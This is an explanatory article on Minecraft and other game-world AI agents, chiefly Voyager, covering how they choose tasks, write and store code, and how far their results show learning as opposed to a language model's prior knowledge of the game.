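# Minecraft and Other Game-World Agents as Previews of Open-Ended Skill Learning

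## Why did researchers use game worlds to study open-ended learning?

A game-world agent is an AI system that plays a video game on its own, usually so that researchers can study how it plans, explores or learns. From 2023 on, many of these agents ran on large language models such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce text. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent of the same name that chose its own tasks in Minecraft, wrote programs to carry them out and stored the programs that worked. For *Project Sid* (2024), the company Altera put many agents into a shared Minecraft world and watched what kind of society they formed.

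Both projects belong to the study of open-ended learning, in which the learner has no fixed end goal and keeps finding new tasks and acquiring new abilities. Chess and Go suit this study badly because a program that plays them has only one thing to get better at. Researchers wanted a world that offered more tasks than anyone could list and took little enough computing power to run thousands of times. Minecraft, which was already on sale, offered such a world.

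### Minecraft's rules and tech tree

The Swedish company Mojang released the full version of Minecraft in 2011, and the game has since sold more than 425 million copies. The player stands in a landscape of cubes and can break almost any of them, carry them and place them elsewhere. In survival mode, the usual setting for research, the player starts with nothing, has to eat, and meets monsters after dark. Dying normally scatters everything the player was carrying, and the items vanish if nobody collects them within five minutes. The game generates each world from a number called a seed, and different seeds produce different landscapes, so a route memorised in one won't work in another.

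Minecraft players choose their own goals. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) chose the game for their research platform, *MineDojo*, because it has no score to maximise and no storyline to follow. They wrote or generated more than 3,000 tasks for it, from surviving a set number of days to building a haunted house with a zombie inside.

The game does have structure, though. *Project Sid* puts the number of distinct items at about 1,000, and a player can make or mine many of them only after obtaining others. Researchers call this order the tech tree. It starts with a log, which the player gets by hitting a tree. The player turns the log into planks, then turns some planks into sticks and others into a crafting table, which is needed for larger recipes. Planks and sticks make a wooden pickaxe, which can mine stone. Stone and sticks make a stone pickaxe, which can mine iron ore. The player then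 builds a furnace from more stone, smelts the ore into ingots with coal or wood as fuel, and makes an iron pickaxe.

Players cannot skip a step. According to Fandom's Minecraft wiki, a player who breaks gold ore with anything weaker than an iron pickaxe gets no ore. Diamonds also require at least an iron pickaxe. Three diamonds and two sticks make a diamond pickaxe, according to Minecraft Search's *Diamond Pickaxe*.

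Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, timed how quickly proficient human players obtained Minecraft's tools. The median player had a crafting table after 50 seconds and stone tools after 2.3 minutes, but fewer than half of the 20-minute sessions produced a diamond pickaxe. Since later items tend to need longer chains of earlier ones, many researchers measure an agent's progress by counting the different items it has obtained. This count is convenient but misses much of what people do in Minecraft. For example, Grbic, Palm and colleagues (2020), in *EvoCraft*, used the game to search automatically for increasingly complex structures, including machines with working circuits. An item count would record almost none of that.

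After the diamond pickaxe, the tree leads out of the starting world. The pickaxe can mine obsidian, a hard black rock, and a lit obsidian frame becomes a portal to the Nether, an underworld of lava. Players can also build the frame without the pickaxe by pouring water over lava, which turns it to obsidian in place. In the Nether, creatures called blazes guard fortresses and drop rods, which the player grinds into powder. The player combines this powder with pearls dropped by creatures called Endermen to make Eyes of Ender. When thrown, an eye flies toward the nearest underground stronghold. The stronghold contains a second portal, which opens onto the End once its twelve sockets are filled with eyes. The Ender Dragon lives there, and ten crystals on stone pillars keep healing it. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, count thirteen dependent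 steps from bare hands to killing the dragon. The credits roll when the dragon dies, but the player then returns to the world and can keep playing indefinitely.

Other games offer some of the same advantages. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, built a toolkit on the dungeon game NetHack that generates new levels automatically, to test whether agents cope with situations they have not met in training. Minecraft also had an enormous written and filmed record. Fan and colleagues gathered more than 730,000 narrated videos, totaling 33 years of footage, along with 6,735 wiki pages and more than 340,000 Reddit posts. They wanted agents to learn from this material as people do. But a language model trained on the open web has effectively been trained on instructions for Minecraft before its first game, and every claim about learning in Minecraft has to account for that prior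 knowledge.

### A definition of open-endedness

The idea of open-endedness is older than language-model agents. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, called it a grand challenge on the scale of AI itself. But people used the word loosely, so Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) tried to define it precisely in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. They imagine a system that produces a sequence of artifacts, such as designs, game strategies or successive versions of an agent, and an observer who tries to predict the later ones from the earlier ones. The system is open-ended for that observer if the artifacts are both novel and learnable.

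Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the artifacts up to time t, and E for the average over chance. The two conditions are then:

- **Novelty.** For every t and every later T there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. However much the observer has seen, something harder to predict is still on its way.
- **Learnability.** For every T and any two earlier times t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more of the history always makes a given artifact easier to predict.

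Novelty and learnability are both required because each rules out cases the other allows. A television showing random static is learnable, since the observer soon works out the statistics of the noise, but after that no frame is more surprising than the last. If someone keeps switching to arbitrary new channels, the observer sees new things but can't learn to predict them, because the old channels give no clue to the next one. Whether a system meets both conditions also depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that designs aircraft. A mouse can learn nothing from the designs, an engineering student finds them new and instructive, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace finds nothing new in them.

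Real observers also stop watching eventually, so the definition allows for open-endedness over a limited time. AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained on a space of 25 billion task variants, kept showing new abilities for about a month of training and then levelled off. Minecraft's tech tree looks limited in the same way. Somebody new to the game would see many surprises that make sense afterwards as an agent progressed from logs to diamonds, but an experienced player could predict most of the sequence. By this definition, the things people build in Minecraft are better candidates for open-endedness, because no list of recipes could cover them all.

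Hughes and colleagues define superhuman AI as a system that does a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. They argue that such a system needs open-ended learning because it must make discoveries people have not made, as human societies do when they accumulate knowledge. A fixed set of training data will not supply those discoveries forever, because an observer who has fully modelled the data can no longer be surprised by it. People also seldom record the process of discovery, including failed guesses and abandoned experiments, in a form that a model could copy. So the system has to produce its own evidence by proposing ideas, testing them and building on the ones that pass.

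The first step is weaker, because a machine could beat every human at a long list of known tasks without ever adding to the list, and many people would still call it superhuman. The second step is largely a forecast. In 2024, Hughes and colleagues expected that progress from scaling up training on passively collected data would soon level off. They conceded two ways around their argument: developers retrain models on fresh data, and a model can recombine ideas within its prompt if something outside it checks the results. They make a stronger case that open-ended learning is the fastest route to superhuman AI than that it is the only one.

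*OpenKAGE* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a Minecraft project, uses a more practical definition based on the agent instead of the observer. The agent must set its own goals, gather knowledge from its experience, and reuse that knowledge to gain new abilities, with no predetermined endpoint. This definition is closer to how most builders of game agents use the term, and it is easier to test.

### How a language model plays a game

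A language model by itself only takes in text and returns text. To turn it into an agent, programmers surround it with software, called a scaffold, that writes the prompts, keeps a memory, offers tools and runs the model in a loop. The model that the scaffold calls is the backbone. Either can be replaced without changing the other, so when a game agent improves, the cause may be the backbone or the scaffold.

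Most of the Minecraft agents built on language models reach the game through PrismarineJS's *Mineflayer*, an open-source library that lets JavaScript programs control a player. The model receives a text description of the player's position, health, inventory and surroundings rather than an image of the screen. It then writes a short program, such as one that walks to given coordinates and mines every iron ore within 16 blocks. Mineflayer runs the program, and the scaffold sends back the result or the error message, which the model uses to write its next attempt. The library contains no instructions for how to play, so, as Faldor and colleagues point out, the agent has to decide what to do and in which order.

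Even so, Mineflayer gives agents a great deal of help. It reports blocks hidden behind solid rock, and an add-on finds paths around obstacles, which a human does by eye. Agents that play from pixels get none of this help. Baker and colleagues trained theirs to look at the screen and use a mouse and keyboard, choosing an action 20 times a second. At that rate, a single log takes 60 attack actions in a row, even for a player already facing the tree, and a diamond pickaxe takes about 24,000 actions. An agent that pressed the attack button at random half the time would get a log less than once in a billion billion tries.

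Wang and colleagues did not test Voyager directly against pixel agents, and they compared it with earlier Minecraft agents only as whole systems. They explained that their work concerned GPT-4's capacity for lifelong learning, not perception or motor control. That seems right, but it limits what their results can show, because an agent that plays through code is much more like a programmer working on a remote machine than a robot in a kitchen.

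### Where an agent keeps what it learns

An agent of this kind can store knowledge in three places, and much of the argument about game worlds depends on which of them produced the agent's results.

The first is the model's weights, the numbers in the neural network that training adjusts. Baker and colleagues' agent stored everything it learned there. Weights can hold a great deal, but new training may overwrite old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. When Baker and colleagues removed a penalty that kept their model close to its earlier self, it got no further than making planks, sticks and crafting tables.

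What a model learns can also be held in its prompt, the text it is given when it answers. A model that reads an error message and corrects its program has in a sense learned something, but the lesson lasts only as long as the message stays in the prompt. Prompts have a maximum length, so the scaffold has to shorten them on long jobs. Faldor and colleagues told their agents to save anything they would still need after the shortening, such as work in progress, to a separate memory.

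That memory is an example of the remaining option, which is to store files and programs outside the model. Voyager stored what it learned as working programs in a skill library, and Wang and colleagues never changed GPT-4's weights. In OpenKAGE, a note has to go back into the prompt, where the model reads it and may or may not follow it. A stored program goes straight into the software that runs the agent's code, so the prompt needs only the program's name and inputs. The agent can then mine iron by calling one function, without working out the steps again.

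An external skill library is useful because people can read it, copy it to an agent with a different underlying model, or delete it. Researchers can test whether an agent needs the library by emptying it and checking whether the agent plays worse.

### What a preview claim asserts

To call a game agent a preview is to predict that abilities that appear under the special conditions of the game will later appear in general use. On Voyager's project page at MineDojo, its makers called the agent a starting point for "powerful generalist agents" and quoted a line from WIRED suggesting that the technology behind ChatGPT could automate many workplace tasks. Baker and colleagues hoped their method would also work for ordinary computer use. Faldor and colleagues write that complex software engineering demands the same long-range coding and teamwork as killing the dragon.

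These predictions can come true in a strong or a weak sense. In the strong sense, workplace agents improve as Voyager did, by setting themselves tasks and storing what they learn. In the weak sense, they gain the predicted abilities through a different mechanism. For example, office agents might come to handle day-long projects because their underlying models improved, without any skill library.

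An agent would provide evidence for the strong sense if it improved with experience while its backbone stayed the same, and got worse when experimenters removed its stored knowledge. Removing one component like this is called an ablation, but Yuan and colleagues remove several at once. They compare the full system with a planner-only agent that has the same backbone and controls but no lasting memory, reflection on past days or skill library. If the planner-only agent did as well, the removed components would not be improving performance. The claim would be stronger if the improvement also held up in places with no wiki, no ready-made library like Mineflayer and no quick way to tell whether a task had succeeded, since much paid work lacks these aids.

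The most serious evidence against open-ended learning in a game world would be that the agent already had the knowledge it appeared to discover. *Lomekwi* (2026), on how language-model agents discover tools, breaks a discovery into parts to show where this happens. To obtain rotten flesh, a player has to find a zombie, recognise that zombies drop it, and kill one. A new player has to discover the second part, but GPT-4 had already learned it in training. Voyager's success at such a task is therefore little evidence of how it would do on one nobody had written about.

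Faldor and colleagues accept the same limit for their much stronger agents. Gemini 4 Argon had learned a great deal about Minecraft and Mineflayer in training, and they describe their run as a test of whether an agent can turn such knowledge into working programs and teamwork over a day-long task, not whether it could play a game it had never seen. Such a result can be good evidence of how well agents will carry out long jobs in well-documented fields but poor evidence of how they learn.

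## How did Voyager choose its own tasks and store what it learned?

Voyager used GPT-4 to choose the next task, write a program to carry it out, and judge whether the program had worked. The cheaper GPT-3.5 did smaller writing jobs, such as describing finished programs. Every call started from a fresh prompt, so the scaffold had to include in it any information GPT-4 needed about earlier attempts.

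Wang and colleagues set out the procedure as pseudocode. In words, it runs like this:

1. The scaffold collects the agent's state (inventory, equipment, surroundings, health, position) and the lists of tasks the agent has completed and failed.
2. GPT-4 receives this information together with a standing goal, to discover as many diverse things as possible, and proposes one task.
3. GPT-3.5 writes a general suggestion for doing the task. The scaffold uses the suggestion and any messages from the game to search the skill library, and retrieves the five most relevant programs.
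4. GPT-4 writes a JavaScript function for the task. Its prompt contains the five programs, a set of ready-made control functions and the agent's state. After a failed round it also contains the previous code and a record of what went wrong.
5. The function runs in the game through Mineflayer. The scaffold collects the game's messages, any error from the JavaScript interpreter, and the agent's new state.
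6. A separate GPT-4 call compares the new state with the task and returns a verdict, with advice if the task has failed.
7. After a success, the scaffold stores the program in the library and adds the task to the completed list. After a failure, the loop goes back to step 3. After four failed rounds, the scaffold records the task as failed and goes back to step 1.

Wang and colleagues measured progress in prompting iterations, each of which is one pass through steps 3 to 6. Their main runs lasted 160 iterations, enough for at least 40 tasks.

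### Choosing a task

Earlier language-model agents for Minecraft usually started with a goal from a person and broke it into steps. In slides for a robot-learning course in October 2023, Yuqi Xie, one of Voyager's developers, asked why the agent should not propose the task itself. Voyager proposes its own tasks using the automatic curriculum of step 2, which is a long prompt and rules for what goes into it.

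Voyager prompts GPT-4 to act as a mentor and reason about the agent's progress before naming a task. The task must be a single short phrase, such as an instruction to mine a certain number of blocks or craft a certain item. It should be new and interesting but not too hard for the agent's current skills and materials. An agent that starts in a desert, for example, should learn to gather sand and cactus before it looks for iron. GPT-4 may repeat a task only when the agent needs more of something. The list of failed tasks helps GPT-4 avoid tasks that are still too hard, though it can assign them again later.

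At the start of a run, the prompt omits most of the agent's state. For the first five tasks, GPT-4 receives the agent's position, equipment and nearby blocks, plus a shortened inventory that covers only basics such as logs, planks and pickaxes. The prompt adds nearby creatures after five completed tasks, the full inventory after seven, the type of landscape after ten, and health, hunger and the time of day after fifteen. Wang and colleagues wanted the curriculum to start with basic skills and broaden as the prompt grew.

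After fifteen tasks, the prompt also includes questions and answers about Minecraft. GPT-3.5 writes five to ten questions, such as which ores a player can find in a sparse jungle, and then answers them. The scaffold can look up wiki pages to help, but Wang and colleagues call this optional because GPT-3.5 could already answer questions about the game well.

*Voyager: An Open-Ended Embodied Agent with Large Language Models* compares the agent's curriculum to novelty search, a family of algorithms that reward behaviour for differing from what came before. A novelty-search program has to calculate that difference. Voyager's scaffold instead shows GPT-4 a list of finished tasks and asks for something new. Voyager therefore relies on GPT-4's knowledge of Minecraft to determine what counts as new and what is feasible next.

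Voyager also had limited freedom in choosing its tasks. People wrote the overall goal, and their prompt told GPT-4 to look for rare resources and upgrade its tools with better materials, which is close to telling it to climb the tech tree. *Voyager Local Implementation Insights* (2026), an outside developer's notes on the released code, adds that the code sets the first task in advance and requires a clean-up task when the inventory is full.

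The most important restriction is a ban on tasks that involve placing, building, planting or trading. Wang and colleagues excluded them because confirming that such a task is complete requires looking at the screen, and Voyager could read only text data such as the player's inventory and vital signs. The rule makes sense for a text-only agent, but it removes most of what makes Minecraft's possible tasks hard to list in advance. The remaining tasks were largely collecting and making items, and the game has a finite number of items.

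### Writing the program for a stone shovel

Wang and colleagues illustrate the coding loop with the example of crafting a stone shovel. The recipe needs two sticks and one piece of cobblestone, which players get by mining stone.

In the round the Voyager paper shows, the program tried to make the sticks without enough planks. A message appeared in the game's chat log: "I cannot make stick because I need: 2 more planks". A second message reported that the shovel was two sticks short. The scaffold copied both messages into the next prompt, along with the code that had produced them.

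GPT-4 then had to explain why the last program had failed, plan the steps and write the code, in that order. The revised function, `craftStoneShovelWithTable`, checks for each ingredient before using it. If the agent has fewer than two sticks, the function counts the agent's acacia planks. If there are fewer than two planks, the function mines an acacia log and turns it into planks. It then makes the sticks and the shovel.

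GPT-4 had to know that planks come from logs and add the missing steps in the right order, but human-written code reported what was missing. *Minecraft Gameplay And Voyager Seed Skills Research* (2026), by the same outside developer, describes how the ready-made crafting function checks the item's name, looks up the recipe and posts a chat message if the agent lacks an ingredient. Wang and colleagues added many such messages to the control functions and told GPT-4 to make its own programs post progress reports too.

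The JavaScript interpreter also provides feedback. In a second example, GPT-4 wrote a program to craft an acacia axe, probably because the agent was carrying acacia wood. Minecraft has no such item, so the program stopped with an error that gave the line number and the unknown name. GPT-4's next version crafted a wooden axe instead.

### Judging whether the task succeeded

GPT-4 proposed Voyager's tasks during the run, so programmers could not write a test for each one in advance. Wang and colleagues instead had GPT-4 check whether each task was complete, which is the self-verification in step 6. The GPT-4 call that does this, named the critic, receives the task and the agent's state after the program has run. It returns its reasoning, a verdict of true or false, and advice if the verdict is false.

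The critic's prompt includes worked examples. If the task is to mine three wood logs, two oak logs and two spruce logs are enough, because exceeding the requirement counts as success. If the task is to craft a wooden pickaxe, an agent that has the planks and sticks but no pickaxe has failed, and the advice is to go to a crafting table and use three planks and two sticks. If the task is to kill a zombie, a piece of rotten flesh in the inventory is enough.

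The critic makes all these judgements from the final state because it does not observe the program running. For an eating task, its instructions treat a full hunger bar as success, so an agent whose bar was full from the start would pass without eating. Such shortcuts are easy to apply and mostly reasonable, but they can cause mistakes with lasting effects, since the verdict determines both when Voyager stops trying and which programs enter the library. If the critic wrongly passes a task, Voyager adds a program that may not work to its skill library.

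### Storing a program and finding it again

Once the critic has approved a program, GPT-3.5 describes it in at most six sentences, without using the function's name. OpenAI's embedding model then turns the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The library stores the program under this embedding. When a new task arrives, the scaffold makes an embedding of GPT-3.5's suggestion and the latest game messages, and looks for the stored descriptions closest to it.

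Xie's slides show this with the task of crafting an iron pickaxe. GPT-3.5's suggestion mentions three iron ingots and two sticks. The search returns programs for smelting iron, making sticks, making a crafting table, making a furnace and crafting a wooden pickaxe. The wooden pickaxe program is a useful model for the new one, and the others supply steps the agent may need on the way. When Wang and colleagues tested 309 searches, the correct skill came first 80.2% of the time and was among the top five 96.5%.

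None of this altered GPT-4 itself, which was no better at Minecraft after 160 iterations than before the first. Jim Fan, an Nvidia researcher who advised the project, compared running code to training and the collection of skills to the trained model, as quoted in The Decoder's *Minecraft bot Voyager programs itself using GPT-4*. The comparison is partly fair, since experience did change what the whole system could do. But training a neural network can affect every answer it gives afterwards, while a stored program makes a difference only if the search finds it or another program calls it.

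### What it means for skills to compound

Wang and colleagues write that Voyager's skills compound because new programs can use old ones as parts. They do not show a later program that uses the stone shovel function, but there are other examples. The stored function `craftWoodenPlanks` calls `mineWoodLog` when the agent has no logs. A function for smelting iron calls `craftFurnace` if there is no furnace, and one for catching fish calls `craftFishingRod` if there is no rod. *Minecraft Gameplay And Voyager Seed Skills Research* lists both `mineWoodLog` and `craftFurnace` among the skills in the released libraries, so Voyager had stored these programs earlier.

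Each such call runs a long stretch of play from one line of code. A program for an iron tool can call a smelting program, which can call a furnace program, so GPT-4 needs to write only the top-level program. Adding a program doesn't change the older ones, which is why Wang and colleagues say the library reduces catastrophic forgetting.

The shovel program, however, doesn't call any stored skills. It gathers wood and makes the sticks and shovel using only control functions that people had written. GPT-4 could often write what it needed from scratch, so a growing library does not by itself show that skills are building on one another. But when Wang and colleagues removed the library, Voyager's progress tended to level off later in a run.

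Voyager's prompt also limited how reusable a skill could be. It called for generic functions, because later programs would build on them. But each function had to take the Minecraft player as its only input, so there was no way to pass in a quantity. As a result, the released skill libraries contain both `mineTenCobblestone` and `mineEightCobblestone`, as well as separate programs for killing one pig and for killing two. A human programmer would have written one function that took the number as an input, as the control function for mining already did.

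Some stored programs also contained errors that their successful run had not exposed, because a program entered the library after one success, whichever path through the code that run had taken. For example, `craftWoodenPlanks` looks for a log in the inventory and mines one if it finds none. It then chooses the planks to match the log it found at the start. This works if the agent already had a log, but if the agent had to mine one, the crafting step fails because the function has no original log to match.

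### Why the agent acted through code

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 write programs instead of choosing one movement at a time because a program can describe a long activity and can be combined with other programs. The fishing skill, for instance, has the agent find water, walk to its edge, and cast until it has caught five fish, trying again if something interrupts a cast. Baker and colleagues' agent, which worked through mouse and keyboard, had to choose each small action separately. Code also suited GPT-4 because the model had learned from a great deal of JavaScript and because the interpreter reports a failed program's errors as text, the only form of input GPT-4 could use.

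Faults like the one in `craftWoodenPlanks` are also much easier to notice in a program than in the weights of a neural network.

The disadvantage is that the computer has to run whatever the model writes. For this reason, *Voyager Local Implementation Insights* rejects the method for its own project and recommends a small set of fixed actions whose inputs the software checks first. That is safer, but the agent can then do only what its designers thought of. Wang and colleagues considered the risk acceptable in a video game and wrote that physical robots would need additional safety constraints.

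### What the researchers gave the agent

The control functions did much of the work in any program Voyager wrote. These were the main ones:

| Function | What it does |
|---|---|
| `exploreUntil` | Travels in one direction until it finds a target or runs out of time |
| `mineBlock` | Finds blocks of a given type within 32 blocks, walks to them and mines them |
| `craftItem` | Walks to a nearby crafting table, looks up the recipe and makes the item |
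| `smeltItem` | Loads a nearby furnace with fuel and material, waits and takes out the product |
| `placeItem` | Puts a block at given coordinates |
| `killMob` | Attacks the nearest creature of a given type and collects what it drops |
| `getItemFromChest`, `depositItemIntoChest` | Walks to a chest and takes items out or puts them in |

GPT-4 could also call Mineflayer directly to eat, sleep, fish or walk to a set of coordinates. The code for aiming, walking and digging existed before the run began, so when Voyager learned to mine iron, it learned when to call `mineBlock`, what tool to hold and where to look first.

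The agent also received exact information about its surroundings. Wang and colleagues describe a list of every type of block within 32 blocks, though the notes on the released code give a much smaller scan of 8 by 2 by 8. The `mineBlock` function searched the full 32 blocks in either case. The prompt told GPT-4 "Do not cheat" and never to search further than 32 blocks.

The agent lost little when it died, because it returned to life near the closest ground with its whole inventory. It also got its crafting table and furnace back after each program, so it did not have to make new ones or remember where it had left them. These measures let exploration continue without interruption, as Wang and colleagues intended, but they also gave the agent little reason to learn caution, which human beginners spend much of their first few nights learning.

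MineDojo's instructions for running the released code call for a world in Creative mode, where players normally have unlimited materials, on the Peaceful setting, which keeps monsters away, and with cheats allowed. These settings probably make the experiments look easier than they were. The messages about missing planks show that the agent still needed materials to craft items. It also collected gunpowder and rotten flesh, which usually come from monsters, so the world was probably not peaceful throughout. Voyager did need cheats, because the code uses commands such as teleportation to rescue a stuck agent.

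Despite all this help, Voyager had a large handicap. It couldn't see the game, because the version of GPT-4 available to Wang and colleagues accepted only text. It could detect that a certain block was nearby, but not whether a wall was straight or a roof had a hole in it. To get around this, they ran a demonstration in which people helped Voyager build a house and a Nether portal, either by looking at the structure and telling GPT-4 what to correct or by dividing the job into smaller steps. Voyager could then build structures that its own curriculum would never have proposed, but only with a human judging the results or choosing the tasks in its place.

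## How much did Voyager learn, and how much did GPT-4 already know?

In 2023, Wang and colleagues gave Voyager and three other agents three runs each, with a limit of 160 prompting iterations per run. Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as its competitors, and travelled 2.3 times as far. It made wooden, stone and iron tools in every run and a diamond tool in one.

No language-model agent of the time worked in Minecraft without changes, so Wang and colleagues adapted three agents from text tasks to compare with Voyager. ReAct alternates written reasoning with actions. Reflexion builds on ReAct by having the model reflect on what went wrong. AutoGPT splits a large goal into smaller ones and works through them. All three received messages from the game or the JavaScript interpreter. Reflexion also got Voyager's self-verification, but none had its automatic curriculum or skill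 library.

The table gives the average number of iterations each agent needed to reach each level of the tech tree, with the number of successful runs in brackets.

| Agent | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | never | never | never | never |
| Reflexion | never | never | never | never |
| AutoGPT | 92 ± 72 (3) | 94 ± 72 (3) | 135 ± 103 (3) | never |
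| Voyager without skill library | 7 ± 2 (3) | 9 ± 4 (3) | 29 ± 11 (3) | never |
| Voyager | 6 ± 2 (3) | 11 ± 2 (3) | 21 ± 7 (3) | 102 (1) |

The best-known claim about Voyager is that it climbed the tech tree up to 15.3 times faster than earlier methods. That figure is for wooden tools, which took AutoGPT an average of 92 iterations and Voyager 6. The ratio is 8.5 for stone tools and 6.4 for iron. AutoGPT's average for wood has a spread of 72, so its three runs must have differed greatly, and a fourth could have changed the ratio substantially.

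AutoGPT's delay also came almost entirely at the start. Once it had a wooden tool, it needed only two more iterations on average to make a stone one, while Voyager needed five. The 15.3 figure therefore mostly reflects how long AutoGPT took to settle on something useful when its only instruction was to explore. Both agents were already making progress by the time they had stone tools, and Voyager then took 10 iterations to get from stone to iron, while AutoGPT took 41. That fourfold difference is still large, but is a better guide to how well the two agents played.

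AutoGPT's iron figure also has a problem. If three runs all succeed by iteration 160 and average 135, their spread is greatest with two runs at 160 and one at 85, which gives a standard deviation of about 43. The Voyager paper's table lists 103. AutoGPT may have run past the 160-iteration limit, or the number may be a misprint.

The diamond result is even weaker evidence. An agent with a one-in-three chance of making a diamond tool would fail three times in a row about 30% of the time, so one success against none doesn't show that Voyager was better at making them.

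Voyager's own figures held up when other researchers ran it. Yu and Lu (2024), in *ADAM*, used a newer version of GPT-4 and found that Voyager needed 8 steps for wooden tools, 10 for stone and 27 for iron. The competitors' figures changed much more. ReAct never made a wooden tool in Wang and colleagues' tests, but Yu and Lu's adaptation of it did so in two runs of three. Voyager still beat ReAct easily, though the size of its lead depended on who had adapted ReAct.

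### Which parts of Voyager mattered

Wang and colleagues then removed or replaced Voyager's components one at a time. When they replaced the automatic curriculum with a random one, the number of items Voyager discovered fell by 93%, which would leave four or five of the original 63. A handwritten curriculum did worse than GPT-4's because it couldn't respond to what the agent was carrying or standing near.

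Removing self-verification cut the number of items Voyager found by 73%, more than removing any other kind of feedback. In another test, Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 only for writing programs. The version in which GPT-4 wrote the programs found 5.7 times as many items.

These results show that Voyager needed its components, but not how much of its performance came from learning and how much from GPT-4's prior knowledge. The random curriculum included items the agent couldn't yet make. GPT-4 mostly avoided proposing such items by drawing on its knowledge of Minecraft. So the ablation with the largest effect removed the component that relied most on that knowledge.

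The skill library is the better place to look for learning, since it started empty and everything in it came from the agent's own play. In the main runs, its effect was small at first. With the library, Voyager took one fewer iteration to reach wooden tools and two more to reach stone tools. It reached iron tools in 21 iterations with the library and 29 without it, though the ranges overlap. This roughly fits the idea that stored programs start to help only once there are enough of them to combine.

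Wang and colleagues ran a more direct test in a fresh world. They emptied the agent's inventory and asked it to obtain a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword, a bucket of lava and a compass. GPT-4 broke each task into steps, and each attempt could last up to 50 iterations. Voyager succeeded in all twelve attempts, averaging between 18 and 21 iterations depending on the task. The skill library reduced the average by between a fifth and a half, since without it Voyager needed 36 iterations for the pickaxe, 30 for the sword, 27 for the lava and 26 for the compass.

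Voyager's library of stored programs also helped a different agent. AutoGPT failed all twelve attempts without the library and succeeded in four when Wang and colleagues gave it access. This is good evidence that the library held something useful AutoGPT's own prompts to GPT-4 did not bring out.

But even without its library, and starting with no items, Voyager succeeded in eleven of the twelve attempts, including two of the three at making a diamond pickaxe. So on these tasks the library improved Voyager's speed much more than it expanded what Voyager could do. The new world also had the same recipes as the old one, so every stored program remained valid.

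Voyager made a single diamond tool in its main runs, but when asked for a diamond pickaxe, it made one in every attempt, in 19 iterations on average. Yu and Lu saw a similar but smaller effect when they added diamonds to Voyager's list of tasks, with the average number of steps falling from 113 to 75. GPT-4 evidently knew how to get diamonds but often did other things first when left to choose.

### What GPT-4 brought with it

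All this suggests a rival account of Voyager, in which GPT-4 had already learned about Minecraft from its training text, and the loop of writing, running and checking code turned that knowledge into working programs. On this account, the agent gained a collection of debugged code but very little new knowledge of the game.

Voyager's mistakes fit the account well. The curriculum sometimes included tasks to make a copper sword or chestplate, neither of which existed in Minecraft at the time. Minecraft did have copper, as well as iron and golden swords, so a copper sword was a reasonable guess. Experience in the game could not have prompted that guess, since the agent had never come across a copper sword. GPT-4 also kept trying to use cobblestone as furnace fuel, which doesn't work, and called control functions that didn't exist.

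The same mistakes show that GPT-4's knowledge had gaps. If it had known the game perfectly, the error messages would have added nothing, and Voyager would rarely have needed several attempts at a task. The loop provided corrections that GPT-4 could not have produced from memory, but they mostly changed details in its existing understanding of the game.

The 5.7-fold gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 is harder to interpret. It shows that much of the performance came from the underlying model, since the scaffold stayed the same. But Wang and colleagues changed only the model that wrote the code, and they attributed the gap to GPT-4's better programming. They are probably right, because GPT-3.5 already knew enough about Minecraft to answer the curriculum's questions. The gap therefore reflects coding ability more than knowledge of the game.

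A cleaner test is to put the agent in a world where what it has read is wrong.

### Worlds with different rules

*Mars* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2024) builds such worlds from Crafter, a simple two-dimensional survival game with 22 achievements, such as collecting wood and making an iron pickaxe. It can change the terrain, so that trees grow beside sand or lava is safe to walk on, and the survival rules, so that cows attack the player. It can also change task dependencies. In one world, mining stone produces diamonds, and a crafting table requires two of them. A program checks that every achievement is still possible and that the world has enough materials.

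One agent that Tang and colleagues tested was a simplified version of Voyager and a related Minecraft agent, JARVIS-1. It ran on GPT-4 and had five episodes to build a skill library. They compared it with ReAct, which had no library, and DreamerV3, which contains no language model and learns by trial and error from rewards. DreamerV3 trained for a million steps in each world, so it adapted far more slowly, but it had no expectations from reading that could mislead it.

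The scores below combine an agent's success rates on the 22 achievements. The formula is S = exp((1/22) Σ ln(1 + sᵢ)) − 1, where sᵢ is the percentage of episodes in which the agent unlocked achievement i. Because of the logarithm, an agent gains more from occasionally managing something difficult than from becoming slightly more reliable at something easy. The last column shows an agent that Tang and colleagues designed, which is described below.

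| World | Skill library | ReAct | DreamerV3 | Rule-writing agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Crafter | 8.3% | 8.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Terrain changed | 11.9% | 7.6% | 13.0% | 11.8% |
| Survival rules changed | 9.7% | 8.0% | 10.8% | 11.0% |
| Task dependencies changed | 1.5% | 4.6% | 12.1% | 6.9% |
| All three changed | 0.2% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 0.6% |

The skill-library agent coped with new terrain and new survival rules, but its performance collapsed when the dependencies changed. DreamerV3 lost only about two points in that world, so it cannot have been much harder except for an agent with prior assumptions about what stone was for. With all three kinds of change, DreamerV3's score also fell a long way, so some of the language-model agents' loss there reflects a more difficult game.

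The library seems to have hurt the agent's performance. ReAct, which decided on one action at a time, scored three times as high as the skill-library agent when dependencies changed. Tang and colleagues explain that the library kept only successful sequences, so it held no record of the failures that would have revealed the new rules. The agent also planned several steps ahead, and one false assumption could ruin the whole plan.

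Tang and colleagues' own agent added a step after every subgoal, successful or not, in which GPT-4 wrote down rules that might explain what had just happened. This raised the score from 1.5% to 6.9% in the world with changed dependencies, but after five episodes the agent had found only about 28% of the true rules. Discovering the rules was the main obstacle. When they gave ReAct the rules of a world with changed survival rules and dependencies, its score rose from 1.3% to 9.2%.

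Yu and Lu made a similar change to Minecraft itself by altering the crafting recipes. With the new recipes, Voyager needed 95 steps instead of 8 to make a wooden tool, and it failed in one of the three runs. It never made an iron tool. Yu and Lu's own agent, ADAM, obtained diamonds in two of three runs.

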